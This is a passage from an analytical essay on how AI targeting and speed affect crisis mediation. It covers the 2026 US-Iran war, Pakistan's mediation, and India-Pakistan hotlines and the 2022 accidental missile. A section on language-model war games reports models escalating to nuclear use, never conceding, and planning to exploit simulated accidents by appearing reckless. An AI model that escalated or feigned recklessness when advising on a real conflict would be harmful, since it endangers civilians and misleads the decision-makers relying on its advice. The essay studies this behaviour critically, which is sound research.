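According to The Economist, people in both forces approved every target, except when air defences faced many incoming missiles at once. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he credited AI with reducing tasks from hours or days to seconds, but did not name the tools. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says it "remains unclear" how closely people checked the software's suggestions.

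On the first day of the war, a missile, probably an American Tomahawk, hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment blamed outdated maps and found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology. Both explanations may be partly right, since software that uses an outdated database will repeat its errors unless someone has time to catch them.

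### Did AI set the pace?

CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets American forces can strike in a day. The best public evidence for its effect comes from army exercises in 2023–24, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But this mainly shows that the software saves staff, because the smaller team did no better than the larger one.

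The pace of the opening day also had other causes. Planners had been able to fill their target lists in advance, and The Economist reports that the two allies probably flew more attack sorties than the United States had on the first day of serious fighting in 1991 or 2003. It says both countries were using AI only "to a limited extent". Much of the air war still followed a fixed routine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions as decades old and suggests that AI could shorten it in future. There is therefore little evidence that AI set the overall pace.

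The case that software helped the campaign keep going is stronger. On 11 March Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target" and that the war might end soon. By then American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, and they hit at least 7,500 more by 6 April, according to CENTCOM. During Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, by contrast, generals complained within 34 days that they had run out of targets. Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Running out of targets gives a government a reason to stop, and software like this could remove that reason. But no public account shows that this is why the war continued after 11 March.

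### Messages through Islamabad

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Trump demands "unconditional surrender" | 6 |
| 22–23 March | Munir speaks to Trump, and Sharif to Iran's president | 22–23 |
| 25 March | Pakistan delivers a 15-point American proposal, which Iran rejects | 25 |
| 5 April | Pakistan proposes a ceasefire in two stages; Iran answers with its own ten points | 36 |
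| 7 April | Trump announces a two-week ceasefire | 38 |
| 11–12 April | Talks in Islamabad end without agreement | 42–43 |
| 21 April | Trump extends the ceasefire | 52 |
| 17 June | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum | 109 |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses | 130 |

Munir got on well with Trump and had cordial relations with Iran's security chiefs, according to Alhurra. That gave Pakistan access to the people on both sides who could stop the fighting. DW writes that Pakistan's government began its diplomacy soon after the first strikes, but the earliest efforts it dates are the calls of 22 and 23 March.

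The American proposal of 25 March was the first detailed offer. Under it, Iran would end its nuclear programme, accept limits on its missiles and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf, which Iran had closed after the attack. Iran rejected the proposal and asked for war reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait.

The two sides began bargaining over a simple pause only in the last three days. On 6 April Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told mediators that Iran's ten points were "a disaster, a catastrophe". NDTV, citing Axios, reported that Pakistani officials then spent the day passing new drafts between Witkoff and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, while the Egyptian and Turkish foreign ministers helped narrow the differences. Washington approved a text for a two-week ceasefire late that night.

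The text still needed the approval of Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, who had not appeared in public since taking over after the first strikes killed his father. For the first time in the war, he told his negotiators to move towards a deal, according to *Axios reveals details of how US and Iran agreed on ceasefire* (Kovalchuk and Protz, 2026).

On 7 April Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reopened the strait by that evening's deadline. An Iranian strike on a Saudi petrochemical plant had infuriated Riyadh. Four Pakistani sources told Shahzad, Cornwell and Shahid (2026, *‘Talks were almost dead’*) that the mediation effort was hours from collapse. One source, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said Pakistan was in direct contact with Trump, Vance, Witkoff, Araghchi and Ahmad Vahidi, a senior commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran then agreed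 to a truce without preconditions.

Pakistani officials had a reason to dramatize their rescue, but Trump also credited them. In his announcement, printed in bne IntelliNews' *Trump agrees to two-week ceasefire with Iran after Pakistani mediation* (2026), he said that Sharif and Munir had asked him to hold off. Their request probably made it easier for him to drop a threat he had made that same day.

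Measured as in the earlier crises, the time to halt was 38 days. More than three weeks passed before the first dated call between Munir and Trump, and another 13 days passed between the first detailed offer and the announcement. The final text took about a day. Nobody has published evidence that either government needed those weeks to work out how to stop.

### A ceasefire with gaps

The agreement halted American and Iranian attacks for two weeks, and Iran was to reopen the strait temporarily, according to Arab News' *Hope rises for Islamabad talks* (2026). Delegations would meet in Islamabad. But the parties disagreed almost at once about its terms. Sharif announced that the ceasefire covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the militant group Hezbollah, but Israel and the United States said it did not. Within hours Israel launched its heaviest attack on Lebanon since the war began. Iran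 fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states that day and let only a few ships through the strait.

The text had been drafted in a day and a half during the war, and its scope was left unsettled. A few more days might have produced a clearer one, but Trump's deadline did not allow them. That deadline was a political choice, and it was the tightest limit on the mediators' time in the whole war. Trump was threatening to bomb power stations and bridges, fixed targets that American planners hardly needed AI to find.

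Vance led the American delegation in Islamabad, where 21 hours of talks failed, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. Trump extended the truce when it was about to expire. *Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks* (Axios, 2026) cites American officials who said that Khamenei was barely communicating and that the generals and civilian negotiators in Tehran openly disagreed. The officials worried that nobody there had the authority to agree to a deal.

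The next agreement took longer still. Pakistan and Qatar worked on a one-page memorandum that would extend the ceasefire and open talks on the nuclear programme. Axios' *U.S. and Iran reach deal but need Trump's final approval, officials say* (2026) reported on 28 May that negotiators had agreed on a 60-day text, and the two presidents signed one 20 days later, after a final push by Qatar. The ceasefire that the agreement was meant to secure lasted three weeks, and American forces were bombing Iran again in July.

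Washington and Tehran each accused the other of breaking the agreement. Fighting later eased, and diplomats in Washington partly credited the channels Pakistan had kept open (Iqbal, *Lull in Iran, US fighting ‘achieved by fresh round of diplomacy’*, 2026). The war still had no settlement on 4 December, when Sharif went to Tehran and offered to host another round of talks (Abbasi, *Pakistan offers to host fresh US-Iran peace talks in Islamabad*, 2026). Iran's president said his country was still committed to the June memorandum (Naharnet, *Pakistan PM, Iran president meet in Tehran*, 2026).

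### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Israel had also attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a war that lasted twelve days. Israel said it struck 900 targets, or about 75 a day by Airwars' count. The United States joined by bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on 23 June Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. That evening Trump announced a ceasefire, which Qatar had helped mediate. It took effect the next day and largely held for eight months.

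The 2026 campaign began at roughly 13 times that daily pace and took three times as long to reach a first pause, so a faster campaign doesn't necessarily mean a shorter war. Airwars' figures for Lebanon are consistent with this. Israel said it hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets on one day in September 2024, and the ceasefire came two months later.

The difference in length probably had more to do with aims. In June 2025 Trump could bomb the nuclear sites, say the job was done and press both sides to stop. In 2026 he demanded surrender from a government whose leader he and Israel had just killed. The June attack also shows how quickly a force can act without modern AI if it has prepared. A guest commentary for RUSI points out that planners had settled on the target and weapon for Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow over several years before the attack.

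### What the speed cost mediators

Neither side gave up its main aims in April. Trump still said that Iran could not enrich uranium, and Iran still wanted sanctions lifted and its frozen assets back. Both agreed to put off these disputes, and most were still unsettled when the fighting resumed in July. The length of the war therefore depended mainly on when each government was willing to stop, and it is hard to find a point at which slower targeting would have led to an earlier first ceasefire.

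But the strikes came so fast that each day of talks allowed much more destruction. At the average rates in the table, American forces had hit roughly 8,800 targets by the time Munir and Trump spoke on 22 March, and they hit about 3,600 more in the 13 days between the first detailed offer and the ceasefire. At least 2,076 people had reportedly died in Iran by then, according to Asia News Network's *Diplomacy pays off* (2026). Kargil's mediators also took weeks, but a slow infantry war did much less damage in the meantime.

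More strikes also create more chances for one of them to wreck the talks. The News, in its account of the June memorandum's negotiation, reports that new strikes, threats or political interventions derailed every apparent breakthrough. This partly supports the fear that fast warfare crowds out diplomacy, but the strike that nearly ended the talks on 7 April came from Iran, the side without AI targeting at scale.

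The attack on Iran's leadership had a more direct effect, because a mediator has to reach someone who can order a halt and the opening strikes had killed many of those people. The new supreme leader was hard to reach and his officials were divided, which slowed Iran's replies for months. Planners had put leaders' homes on the Israeli target list before the war, and it is not known how much AI helped to find them. In May 2025 India hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear planners, but Rubio could still call Munir the same morning.

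### How far this applies to India and Pakistan

Iran could not strike back at anything like the same rate. By 10 March, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, had reported that Iranian missile attacks were down 90 per cent and drone attacks 83 per cent. The United States could therefore keep bombing while diplomats talked. India and Pakistan can both hit each other's air bases, and each would have to worry that the other's software would find its launchers first. The United States faced much less of that pressure to fire early, so the war provides little evidence of what happens when both sides have AI targeting.

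Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so American forces could hunt for its missile launchers without wondering whether they were destroying part of a nuclear arsenal. India would find that much harder to rule out when striking Pakistan's missiles. Faisal, Khan and Saadia (2026) write in *Pakistan’s New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* that Pakistan kept its Babur cruise missiles out of the May 2025 fighting because its nuclear command holds all of them, and preparing one might have looked like preparation for a nuclear strike. If India used AI to strike launchers at even a fraction of the American rate, it might hit a Babur within days, and Pakistan would have to decide what India had meant by it. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, outsiders also had less reason to hurry, which may help explain why the war went on for weeks before mediators made much progress.

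The other difference is that the United States was fighting. In South Asia it has been the mediator with the most to offer and to threaten, as it showed with the loan to Pakistan in 1999. Pakistan had no comparable leverage over Washington, although BBC's *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds* reports that its work as a go-between has raised its standing there. Pakistan could carry messages, offer a venue and ask Trump to wait. Trump could set the deadline, extend the truce or leave an agreed text unsigned for weeks, and no outside power could make him hurry.

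## War games and simulations of faster crises

Researchers have had to use simulations to study fast crises between two nuclear-armed rivals. They put people, or more recently language models, in charge of imaginary countries, start a conflict and record what happens. They can also replay a game with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a real crisis. Most of these games have no mediators and count time in turns instead of hours.

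### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes an early war game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players could choose how independently their machines acted, which gave them some means of slowing events, but they used the setting to show resolve. This was one exploratory game, and RAND's summary mentions no mediator and gives no timings.

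In the RAND commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who contributed to that report, argued that machine speed might hinder diplomacy. A side that slows its attacks to make room for talks relies on the enemy noticing, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. Laird was writing about the United States and Russia, and his argument was not a result of the game. It also applies to 10 May 2025, when Pakistan's foreign minister announced a "virtual pause" on television nearly two hours before the two armies agreed to stop. A munition circling in search of radars could not hear that announcement and hold back, as Indian commanders could.

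The US Naval Postgraduate School ran games about India and Pakistan. The first, *South Asian Stability Workshop*, took place in Colombo in March 2013 with former officers, civilians and academics from India, Pakistan and the United States. The Indians and Pakistanis formed national teams and played three moves in a crisis set in 2018. *South Asian Stability Workshop 2.0 A Crisis Simulation Report* (Khan, Wueger and colleagues, 2016) describes a second game, held in Kuala Lumpur in 2015, which looked for ways a crisis could escalate by mistake on land, at sea and in the air. The plan for that game, *South Asia Crisis Simulation Exercise 2.0*, listed the international community's role in managing crises as one of the questions to explore. But a three-move game like the one in Colombo is too coarse to show whether a mediator's call would arrive before the next strike.

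Two games that BASIC held in Bahrain in February 2026 come closer. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Indian and Pakistani participants played two invented countries, Yellow, which resembles India, and Purple, which resembles Pakistan. Each team had eight roles, including an officer who could use a military hotline. The story opens in August 2028 with an explosion in Yellow's capital, and two weeks later Yellow bombs a suspected training camp in Purple. The organisers imposed that strike so they could study what came after it, and some participants objected to it. The games therefore skip the wait before the first strike, when mediators have had the most time.

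BASIC also deliberately kept third parties out, to see whether the players could stop without them. Diplomats could ask to meet outside governments, played by BASIC's staff, but those governments would not intervene in any significant way. At key moments, the players still looked to the fictional United States and China for help that favoured their own side, and were frustrated when none came. This gives some support to Yusuf's idea that each rival also acts with the third party in mind.

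In the first game the Indians played Yellow and the Pakistanis played Purple. Yellow used the hotline to say that its strike had not been meant to harm Purple as a state. Purple answered that it would restore its sovereignty "come what may". Later Purple stopped taking Yellow's calls and turned down an approach from the simulated United States that might have led to a way out. The game ended with no ceasefire in sight. Pakistan's army had likewise rebuffed India's call on 7 May 2025. In both cases the side that had just been hit did not want to talk until it had hit back, and the Pakistani players may have been drawing on their memory of that day.

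In the second game, the two groups swapped countries. They used the hotline far more, but the fighting became more intense and came closer to nuclear use. The players only then began to fear the crisis itself more than each other, and they agreed to a tentative ceasefire. Wheeler and colleagues think this change in what the players feared helped produce the ceasefire. If they are right, speed is a problem even when leaders have a hotline, because a fast exchange of strikes could cross the nuclear threshold before leaders became frightened enough to stop.

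One game is limited evidence for that conclusion. The second game differed from the first in both who played which country and how much the teams talked, so it is hard to say what caused the different outcome. The ceasefire does suggest that the two sides can stop without a mediator, which Yusuf says they have never done in a serious crisis, but they escalated further first. The organisers also paused after each of the four rounds to decide what the moves had achieved, so nobody had to reach a prime minister while the next missiles were being prepared.

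A student exercise at George Mason University had a more useful set of players for studying mediation, because the outside powers had their own teams with their own interests. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project divided final-year students into teams for Pakistan, India, China, the United States and Saudi Arabia, and gave them a crisis that began with an attack by Baluch separatists. They played under severe time pressure in two parallel sessions. The exercise was designed for teaching and the players were not officials, so it is weak evidence of how real governments would behave.

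### Language models in command

Language models make it easy to repeat a war game many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time run eight invented nations, loosely based on real ones. Each of the 14 turns stood for a day. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The game had three possible openings: a quiet one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

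Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in war games, and all five escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, but nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the training on human feedback that commercial models get, escalated most. The researchers warned that their prompts had probably affected the results.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how much the settings and prompts mattered. They repeated the quiet opening with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. The table gives the average escalation score per nation, with higher scores for more violent or threatening actions.

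| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 6.37 | |
| Less random output | 3.33 | −48% |
| Extra instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Extra instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | −57% |

The original settings produced about six nuclear attacks in ten runs, while the de-escalation instruction, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, produced none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. But their score does not measure whether a nation protected its interests, so a model that always gave way would have scored very well. A general who wants to win could probably also make a model more aggressive with an equally short instruction.

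*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their makers have since released stronger ones. Pairs of models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at once, and each could announce one action and take another. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a token one to surrender, but none ever did, and those that stepped back only fought less hard.

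Nine of the games had no deadline and twelve did, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two sets. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and typically escalated as far as nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically escalated to threatening all-out nuclear war. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with deadlines. The deadline games also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. Still, a mediator who sets a deadline to hurry the talks might change the advice each side gets from its software, at least if the side that is behind expects to lose when time runs out.

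Payne finds it puzzling that no model conceded anything, and suggests that training may be the cause. I think the rules for resolving each turn (described in the appendix) explain much of it. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Giving way meant losing territory, as the results of earlier turns showed the models.

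That makes the 95 per cent figure weak evidence about what the same models would advise in a crisis where escalation brings no automatic reward.

The game also included accidents. It sometimes replaced a model's move with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the move. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. In some of their written reasoning, the models planned to exploit the mistake by looking reckless. After something like the crash at Kirana Hills, a mediator could carry an explanation between the two sides, but Payne's game had no third player, so the opponent saw the violent move and had nobody neutral to ask about it. Payne lists crises with more than two parties as future work.

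League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from a similar idea. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old and bitter border dispute, and this is the language-model game that most resembles India and Pakistan. In the first version, the players avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

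League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs of a single model to find out. The third version is probably the most relevant to a real headquarters, since commanders would give a planning tool an objective. They would presumably also tell it to avoid a nuclear war, an instruction that none of the three versions included.

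People may behave differently from any of these models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario.

| Study | Mediator | How time passed | Who could stop the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues | Shut out by the organisers | Four rounds with breaks between them | The two teams, by agreement |
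| Rivera and colleagues | No nation had the role, but any could send messages | 14 turns of one day | Each nation, but only for itself |
| Elbaum and Panter | As in Rivera and colleagues | As in Rivera and colleagues | As in Rivera and colleagues |
| Payne | None | Up to 40 turns, with a deadline in 12 games | Either side, by surrendering |
| League and Dawson | None; two countries only | Several turns | Either side, through moves it wrote itself |

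Rivera and colleagues came closest to including a mediator, perhaps unintentionally. When one nation in their simulation invaded another, the other six could send messages to both. Their escalation score adds up the severity of each action, so it cannot show whether a message from a third nation ever calmed a fight. But they published their data, and someone could search it for such cases with little effort.

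### Weighing escalation against de-escalation

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, did not run a game. From past cases and published research, the three judged how AI would affect each step by which a smaller war could turn into a war between great powers. They multiply four terms:

risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that this escalates × (1 − chance that de-escalation works)

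The last term is where mediators come in. Suppose that de-escalation works 95 times in 100, which leaves five failures. If it starts to work only 90 times in 100, there are ten failures and the risk has doubled, although the success rate has fallen by only about a twentieth. Raising the chance of escalation by a twentieth would raise the risk by just a twentieth. So if mediation usually works, as it has in South Asia, a small loss of capacity matters more than a similar rise in pressure. (These numbers are only an illustration. Kempkey and colleagues judge which way each term will move and do not estimate how far.)

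They think escalation is "somewhat likely" to increase in the near term, partly because of shorter decision times, and that the capacity to de-escalate is "somewhat likely" to deteriorate, because AI-made disinformation will make it harder to know what is going on. AI tools for communication and early warning could offset or even reverse that deterioration. They acknowledge that the strongest evidence against them is that dozens of Cold War proxy wars never led to a direct war between the superpowers. They answer that crisis management succeeded under constant pressure and had hours to work with.

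Shorter gaps between strikes make leaders more likely to escalate and give a mediator less time to stop them. Shorter decision times therefore belong in both terms, and counting them only as escalation pressure understates their effect. The paper also wrongly describes India and Pakistan as having great powers behind them on opposing sides for the first time. In the 1971 war, the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China leaned towards Pakistan.

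### An experiment with a mediator and a clock

None of these studies varied how much time a mediator had. An experiment that did could combine the invented countries of the Bahrain games with the five-team format of the student exercise. Former Indian and Pakistani officials would play the two rivals. Other teams would play the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, each with its own interests and incomplete intelligence.

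The game would start with the fighting under way, at a point like Vance's call to Modi, and run for 24 hours in real time with the teams working in shifts. Mediators would have to place calls and wait for people who were asleep or in meetings. They would also have to let the Indian side say that nobody had mediated. Running the clock six times faster to save money would spoil the result, because people cannot think or negotiate that much faster.

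The organisers would randomly vary how long each side's staff need to prepare another wave of strikes, say twelve hours in some games and two in others, and whether the prime minister approves each wave or a commander has permission in advance. They could shorten the preparation time without real AI by handing over the target list sooner. Some games should also exclude the mediators, as BASIC did, to test whether the rivals would have stopped without them.

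The main result would be whether both armies received orders to stop before a strike the organisers had marked in advance as especially dangerous, such as one on an air base beside a nuclear headquarters. The organisers would also time each step of the halt. If AI targeting is dangerous by itself, the two-hour games should go worse even when a prime minister approves every wave. If political decisions take up most of the time, as they did in May 2025, faster preparation should cause harm mainly where commanders already have permission to fire.

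It would take a lot of games to find out. Suppose that mediators succeed in 80 per cent of the slow games and 40 per cent of the fast ones. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of games needed at each speed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.4)² ≈ 20.

BASIC ran two games. Testing both speeds under both approval rules would take about 80, plus any without mediators, and each would occupy dozens of experienced people for a day.

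Language models could narrow the choice first, by playing hundreds of cheap versions to find out which conditions seem to matter. The games would need several different models, because running one model a thousand times repeats its biases. The models might also reproduce history from their training data. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. A model trained on accounts of Kargil and May 2025 could likewise produce a well-timed American phone call, so some versions should have a Washington that is distracted or openly backs one side.

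League and Dawson point out that games push human players towards action much more than real life does, and players in a conference room in Bahrain would be in no danger if they guessed wrong. The experiment would probably exaggerate how often crises get out of hand, but it could still show whether this happens more often when the next wave is ready in two hours instead of twelve.

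## The hotlines, the notification agreements and the missile fired by mistake in 2022

India and Pakistan also have ways to prevent a war without a mediator. Over about four decades they have set up two telephone hotlines and promised to warn each other about military exercises, missile tests and nuclear accidents. Hardly any of these arrangements covered the cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan on 9 March 2022.

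| Agreed | Arrangement | What it provides | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1991 | DGMO hotline | Calls between the two armies' operations chiefs | Neither side has to answer |
| 1988 | No attacks on nuclear facilities | A ban on action aimed at damaging any nuclear installation, and a yearly exchange of lists | The lists are incomplete and probably omit weapons sites |
| 1991 | Exercises and troop movements | Advance notice; ships stay three nautical miles apart | Each side can blame the other for a breach |
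| 1991 | Airspace | Combat aircraft stay 10 km from the border | Missiles and drones |
| 1999 | Lahore memorandum | A plan for reducing nuclear risks | Left the details to later agreements |
| 2004 | Foreign secretaries' hotline | Urgent calls between the two top career diplomats | Neither side has to call |
| 2005 | Ballistic missile tests | Three days' notice of a test | Cruise missiles and air-defence missiles |
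| 2007 | Nuclear weapon accidents | Immediate notice | Accidents with conventional weapons |

### What the agreements say

*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024), a paper for the Stanley Center, calls the 1988 agreement the only instrument between India and Pakistan that the two countries have carried out without fail. It came into force in January 1991, and they have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every year since 1992, even in crises. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), the lists leave out newly built facilities, and specialists assume that they also omit sites connected with nuclear weapons.

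The text bans "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation, so India did not break the agreement if one of its munitions fell on the Kirana Hills by accident in May 2025, as General Chauhan says. The agreement also does not cover Nur Khan air base, which is not a nuclear installation, although it is close to the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning.

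The April 1991 *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, in the PA-X database of peace agreements, covers aircraft with crews. Combat aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres from the other side's airspace, or 5 kilometres if they fly from certain bases near the border. Unarmed transport aircraft may come as close as one kilometre. If an aircraft strays by accident, its side must investigate promptly and send the results to the other air force through diplomats. For urgent matters, both sides are to use the telephone line between the two army headquarters.

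The 1991 airspace agreement does not mention missiles or drones. A lawyer might argue that a surveillance drone counts as a "reconnaissance" aircraft, which the text lists, but that would hardly help with hundreds of cheap attack drones crossing in one night.

Even with crewed aircraft, the agreement has not always prevented violence. On 10 August 1999, Indian radar picked up a Pakistani navy patrol plane, an Atlantique, at 10:51 am, and it reached the border three minutes later, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian institute that studies air power. The plane came closer to the border than the agreement allowed at least twice. Indian fighters shot it down, killing all 16 people on board. The agreement sets out what the side that strays should report afterwards, but not how the other side should treat the aircraft in the meantime.

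In the Lahore memorandum of February 1999, the two governments promised to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents. Pakistani soldiers were already moving into the heights above Kargil that winter. The war there and the 2001–02 standoff delayed the detailed agreements for years.

The 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each side to give at least three days' notice before a five-day period in which it may test a ballistic missile. Tests must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border, and the planned impact area at least 75. Arms Control Today reported that the agreement left out cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way and can change course, although Pakistan had tested its first one less than two months before the signing. The agreement also left out air-defence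 missiles, two of which India tested on the day of the signing. A Pakistani official said that both countries had reservations and that the text covered what they could manage at the time. They hoped to go further later, but the agreement still did not cover cruise missiles when the Stimson Center reviewed it in 2024.

The 2007 agreement requires each side to tell the other immediately about an accident with a nuclear weapon that could spread radiation or start a nuclear war, using either hotline or any other channel. Under the signed text in India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, neither government may share what it learns this way with a third party without the other's consent, except on matters of environment, public health or safety. If India told Pakistan about an accident, Pakistan would need India's permission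 to share the technical details with a mediator such as Washington, which might be the only outsider able to confirm them. In a real emergency, Pakistan would probably share them anyway or rely on the safety exception.

The 2007 agreement lasts only five years at a time, and both governments have to approve each extension, whereas the missile-test agreement renews automatically. The Pakistani foreign ministry's *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017) announced an extension to 2022. It is unclear whether they extended it again. If they did not, it expired about two weeks before India fired a missile by mistake.

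### The missile of 9 March 2022

Pakistan's military said its radar picked up a fast object over India at 6:43 pm Pakistani time. It turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and crashed near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab, at 6:50 pm. The object was a BrahMos cruise missile with no warhead, and it damaged property but hurt nobody.

The essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* says India launched the missile from Sirsa. It estimates that Pakistani operators needed 60 to 90 seconds to identify the missile, and that commanders had two to three minutes between detection and impact. These estimates do not come from Pakistani radar records. The essay also says the missile flew 250–300 kilometres inside Pakistan, but Pakistan's military put that distance at 124 kilometres, so the essay's figure may be the length of the whole flight. At roughly a kilometre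 a second, the missile would have covered 124 kilometres in just over two minutes, so the estimate of two to three minutes looks reasonable for the part of the flight inside Pakistan.

Radar could show the missile's speed and course, but not what it was carrying or whether anyone had meant to fire it. AI might help operators recognise a BrahMos sooner, but it would not answer either question. Pakistan did have other clues that the launch might be a mistake. The missile came alone, on an evening when the two countries were not in a crisis, and a government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to send one missile to a small town. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

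India could have explained the accident as soon as it knew about it. But its foreign secretary did not call his Pakistani counterpart that day, according to the Stimson Center. Moeed Yusuf, who was then Pakistan's national security adviser, complained that the Indian authorities had not informed Pakistan immediately, which suggests that they had not used the army hotline to explain either. Pakistan's military announced the incident on 10 March. India admitted on 11 March that the missile was its own and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. (The essay dates the admission to 12 March.)

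After an inquiry, India's air force said in August 2022 that three officers had departed from standard procedures, so India's first public explanation had been incomplete at best. The government dismissed the officers. The essay says they were court-martialled, but the news report it cites says the air force sacked them. Within the first hour, before the cause was known, an Indian official could have rung Islamabad with the information Pakistan needed most, which was that the missile was Indian, that it carried no warhead, and that no others were coming.

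The Stimson Center argues that Pakistan would have been better prepared if the 2005 agreement had covered cruise missiles. I doubt it would have made much difference here. India was not testing the missile, so it had no test to announce, and the Center accepts that notice could not have prevented the launch. An unannounced missile might have worried Pakistan more under such a rule, because its officers could have ruled out a stray test. The rule would be more useful for ordinary tests that go off course, and during a crisis, when any launch looks like an attack.

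### Why a mediator cannot help in time

In May 2025, 18 hours passed between Vance's call to Modi and the agreement to stop fighting. The missile fired by mistake in 2022 was in the air for only a few minutes, so it would have landed before an American official heard about it.

A direct call would probably have come too late as well. Someone at the launch site would have had to realise what had happened, report it up the chain and get permission to admit it. Then the right person in Pakistan would have had to answer the telephone, believe the caller and warn the air-defence crews. The two governments set up the foreign secretaries' hotline partly with this danger in mind, but two civil servants can hardly do all this before a missile lands. Rahul Bedi, a defence analyst quoted by SpaceWar in 2005, said that missiles take only three to four minutes to fly between the countries, so "you need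 very, very quick action".

India took two days to admit the 2022 launch, so another eight minutes of flight would have made no difference. The essay on missile speed argues that a slower missile, taking eight to twelve minutes to arrive, would have allowed time for a hotline call. That may be right when both governments want to talk and have officers waiting by the telephone.

The time for explanations comes after impact, and Pakistan decided how long that time would last. It could wait because one missile could not disarm it, as was also the case at Nur Khan in 2025. India could have used that time to explain the launch directly, and a third party could have supported its explanation. The US State Department did so five days after the launch, saying it had no indication that the launch was anything other than an accident. India had already admitted the mistake by then, so the American statement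 added little.

Pakistan would have found it much harder to wait if the same missile had landed on the evening of 9 May 2025. Its commanders were expecting an attack and preparing their own, and India had already fired missiles at Pakistan that week. They would have had little reason to believe it was an accident, and the two governments had spent three days disputing who had fired what. A truthful call from India might still have helped, but only if Pakistan had answered and believed it.

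### The army hotline's record

The DGMO hotline is the busier of the two lines. Staff officers normally talk over it once a week, and the Directors General speak when something more serious happens. The two sides can use it to deal with firing along the Line of Control or a soldier who has wandered across it, without either government having to announce that it is negotiating.

Lieutenant General D. S. Hooda, who once led the Indian army's Northern Command, wrote in *Media, missiles and mistrust* just after the May 2025 fighting that the hotline "is only effective for minor tactical matters, and only in peacetime." Much of the record supports him. The line was out of use during the 2001–02 standoff. On 7 May 2025 Pakistan rebuffed India's approach, and on 10 May a Pakistani call went unanswered for hours.

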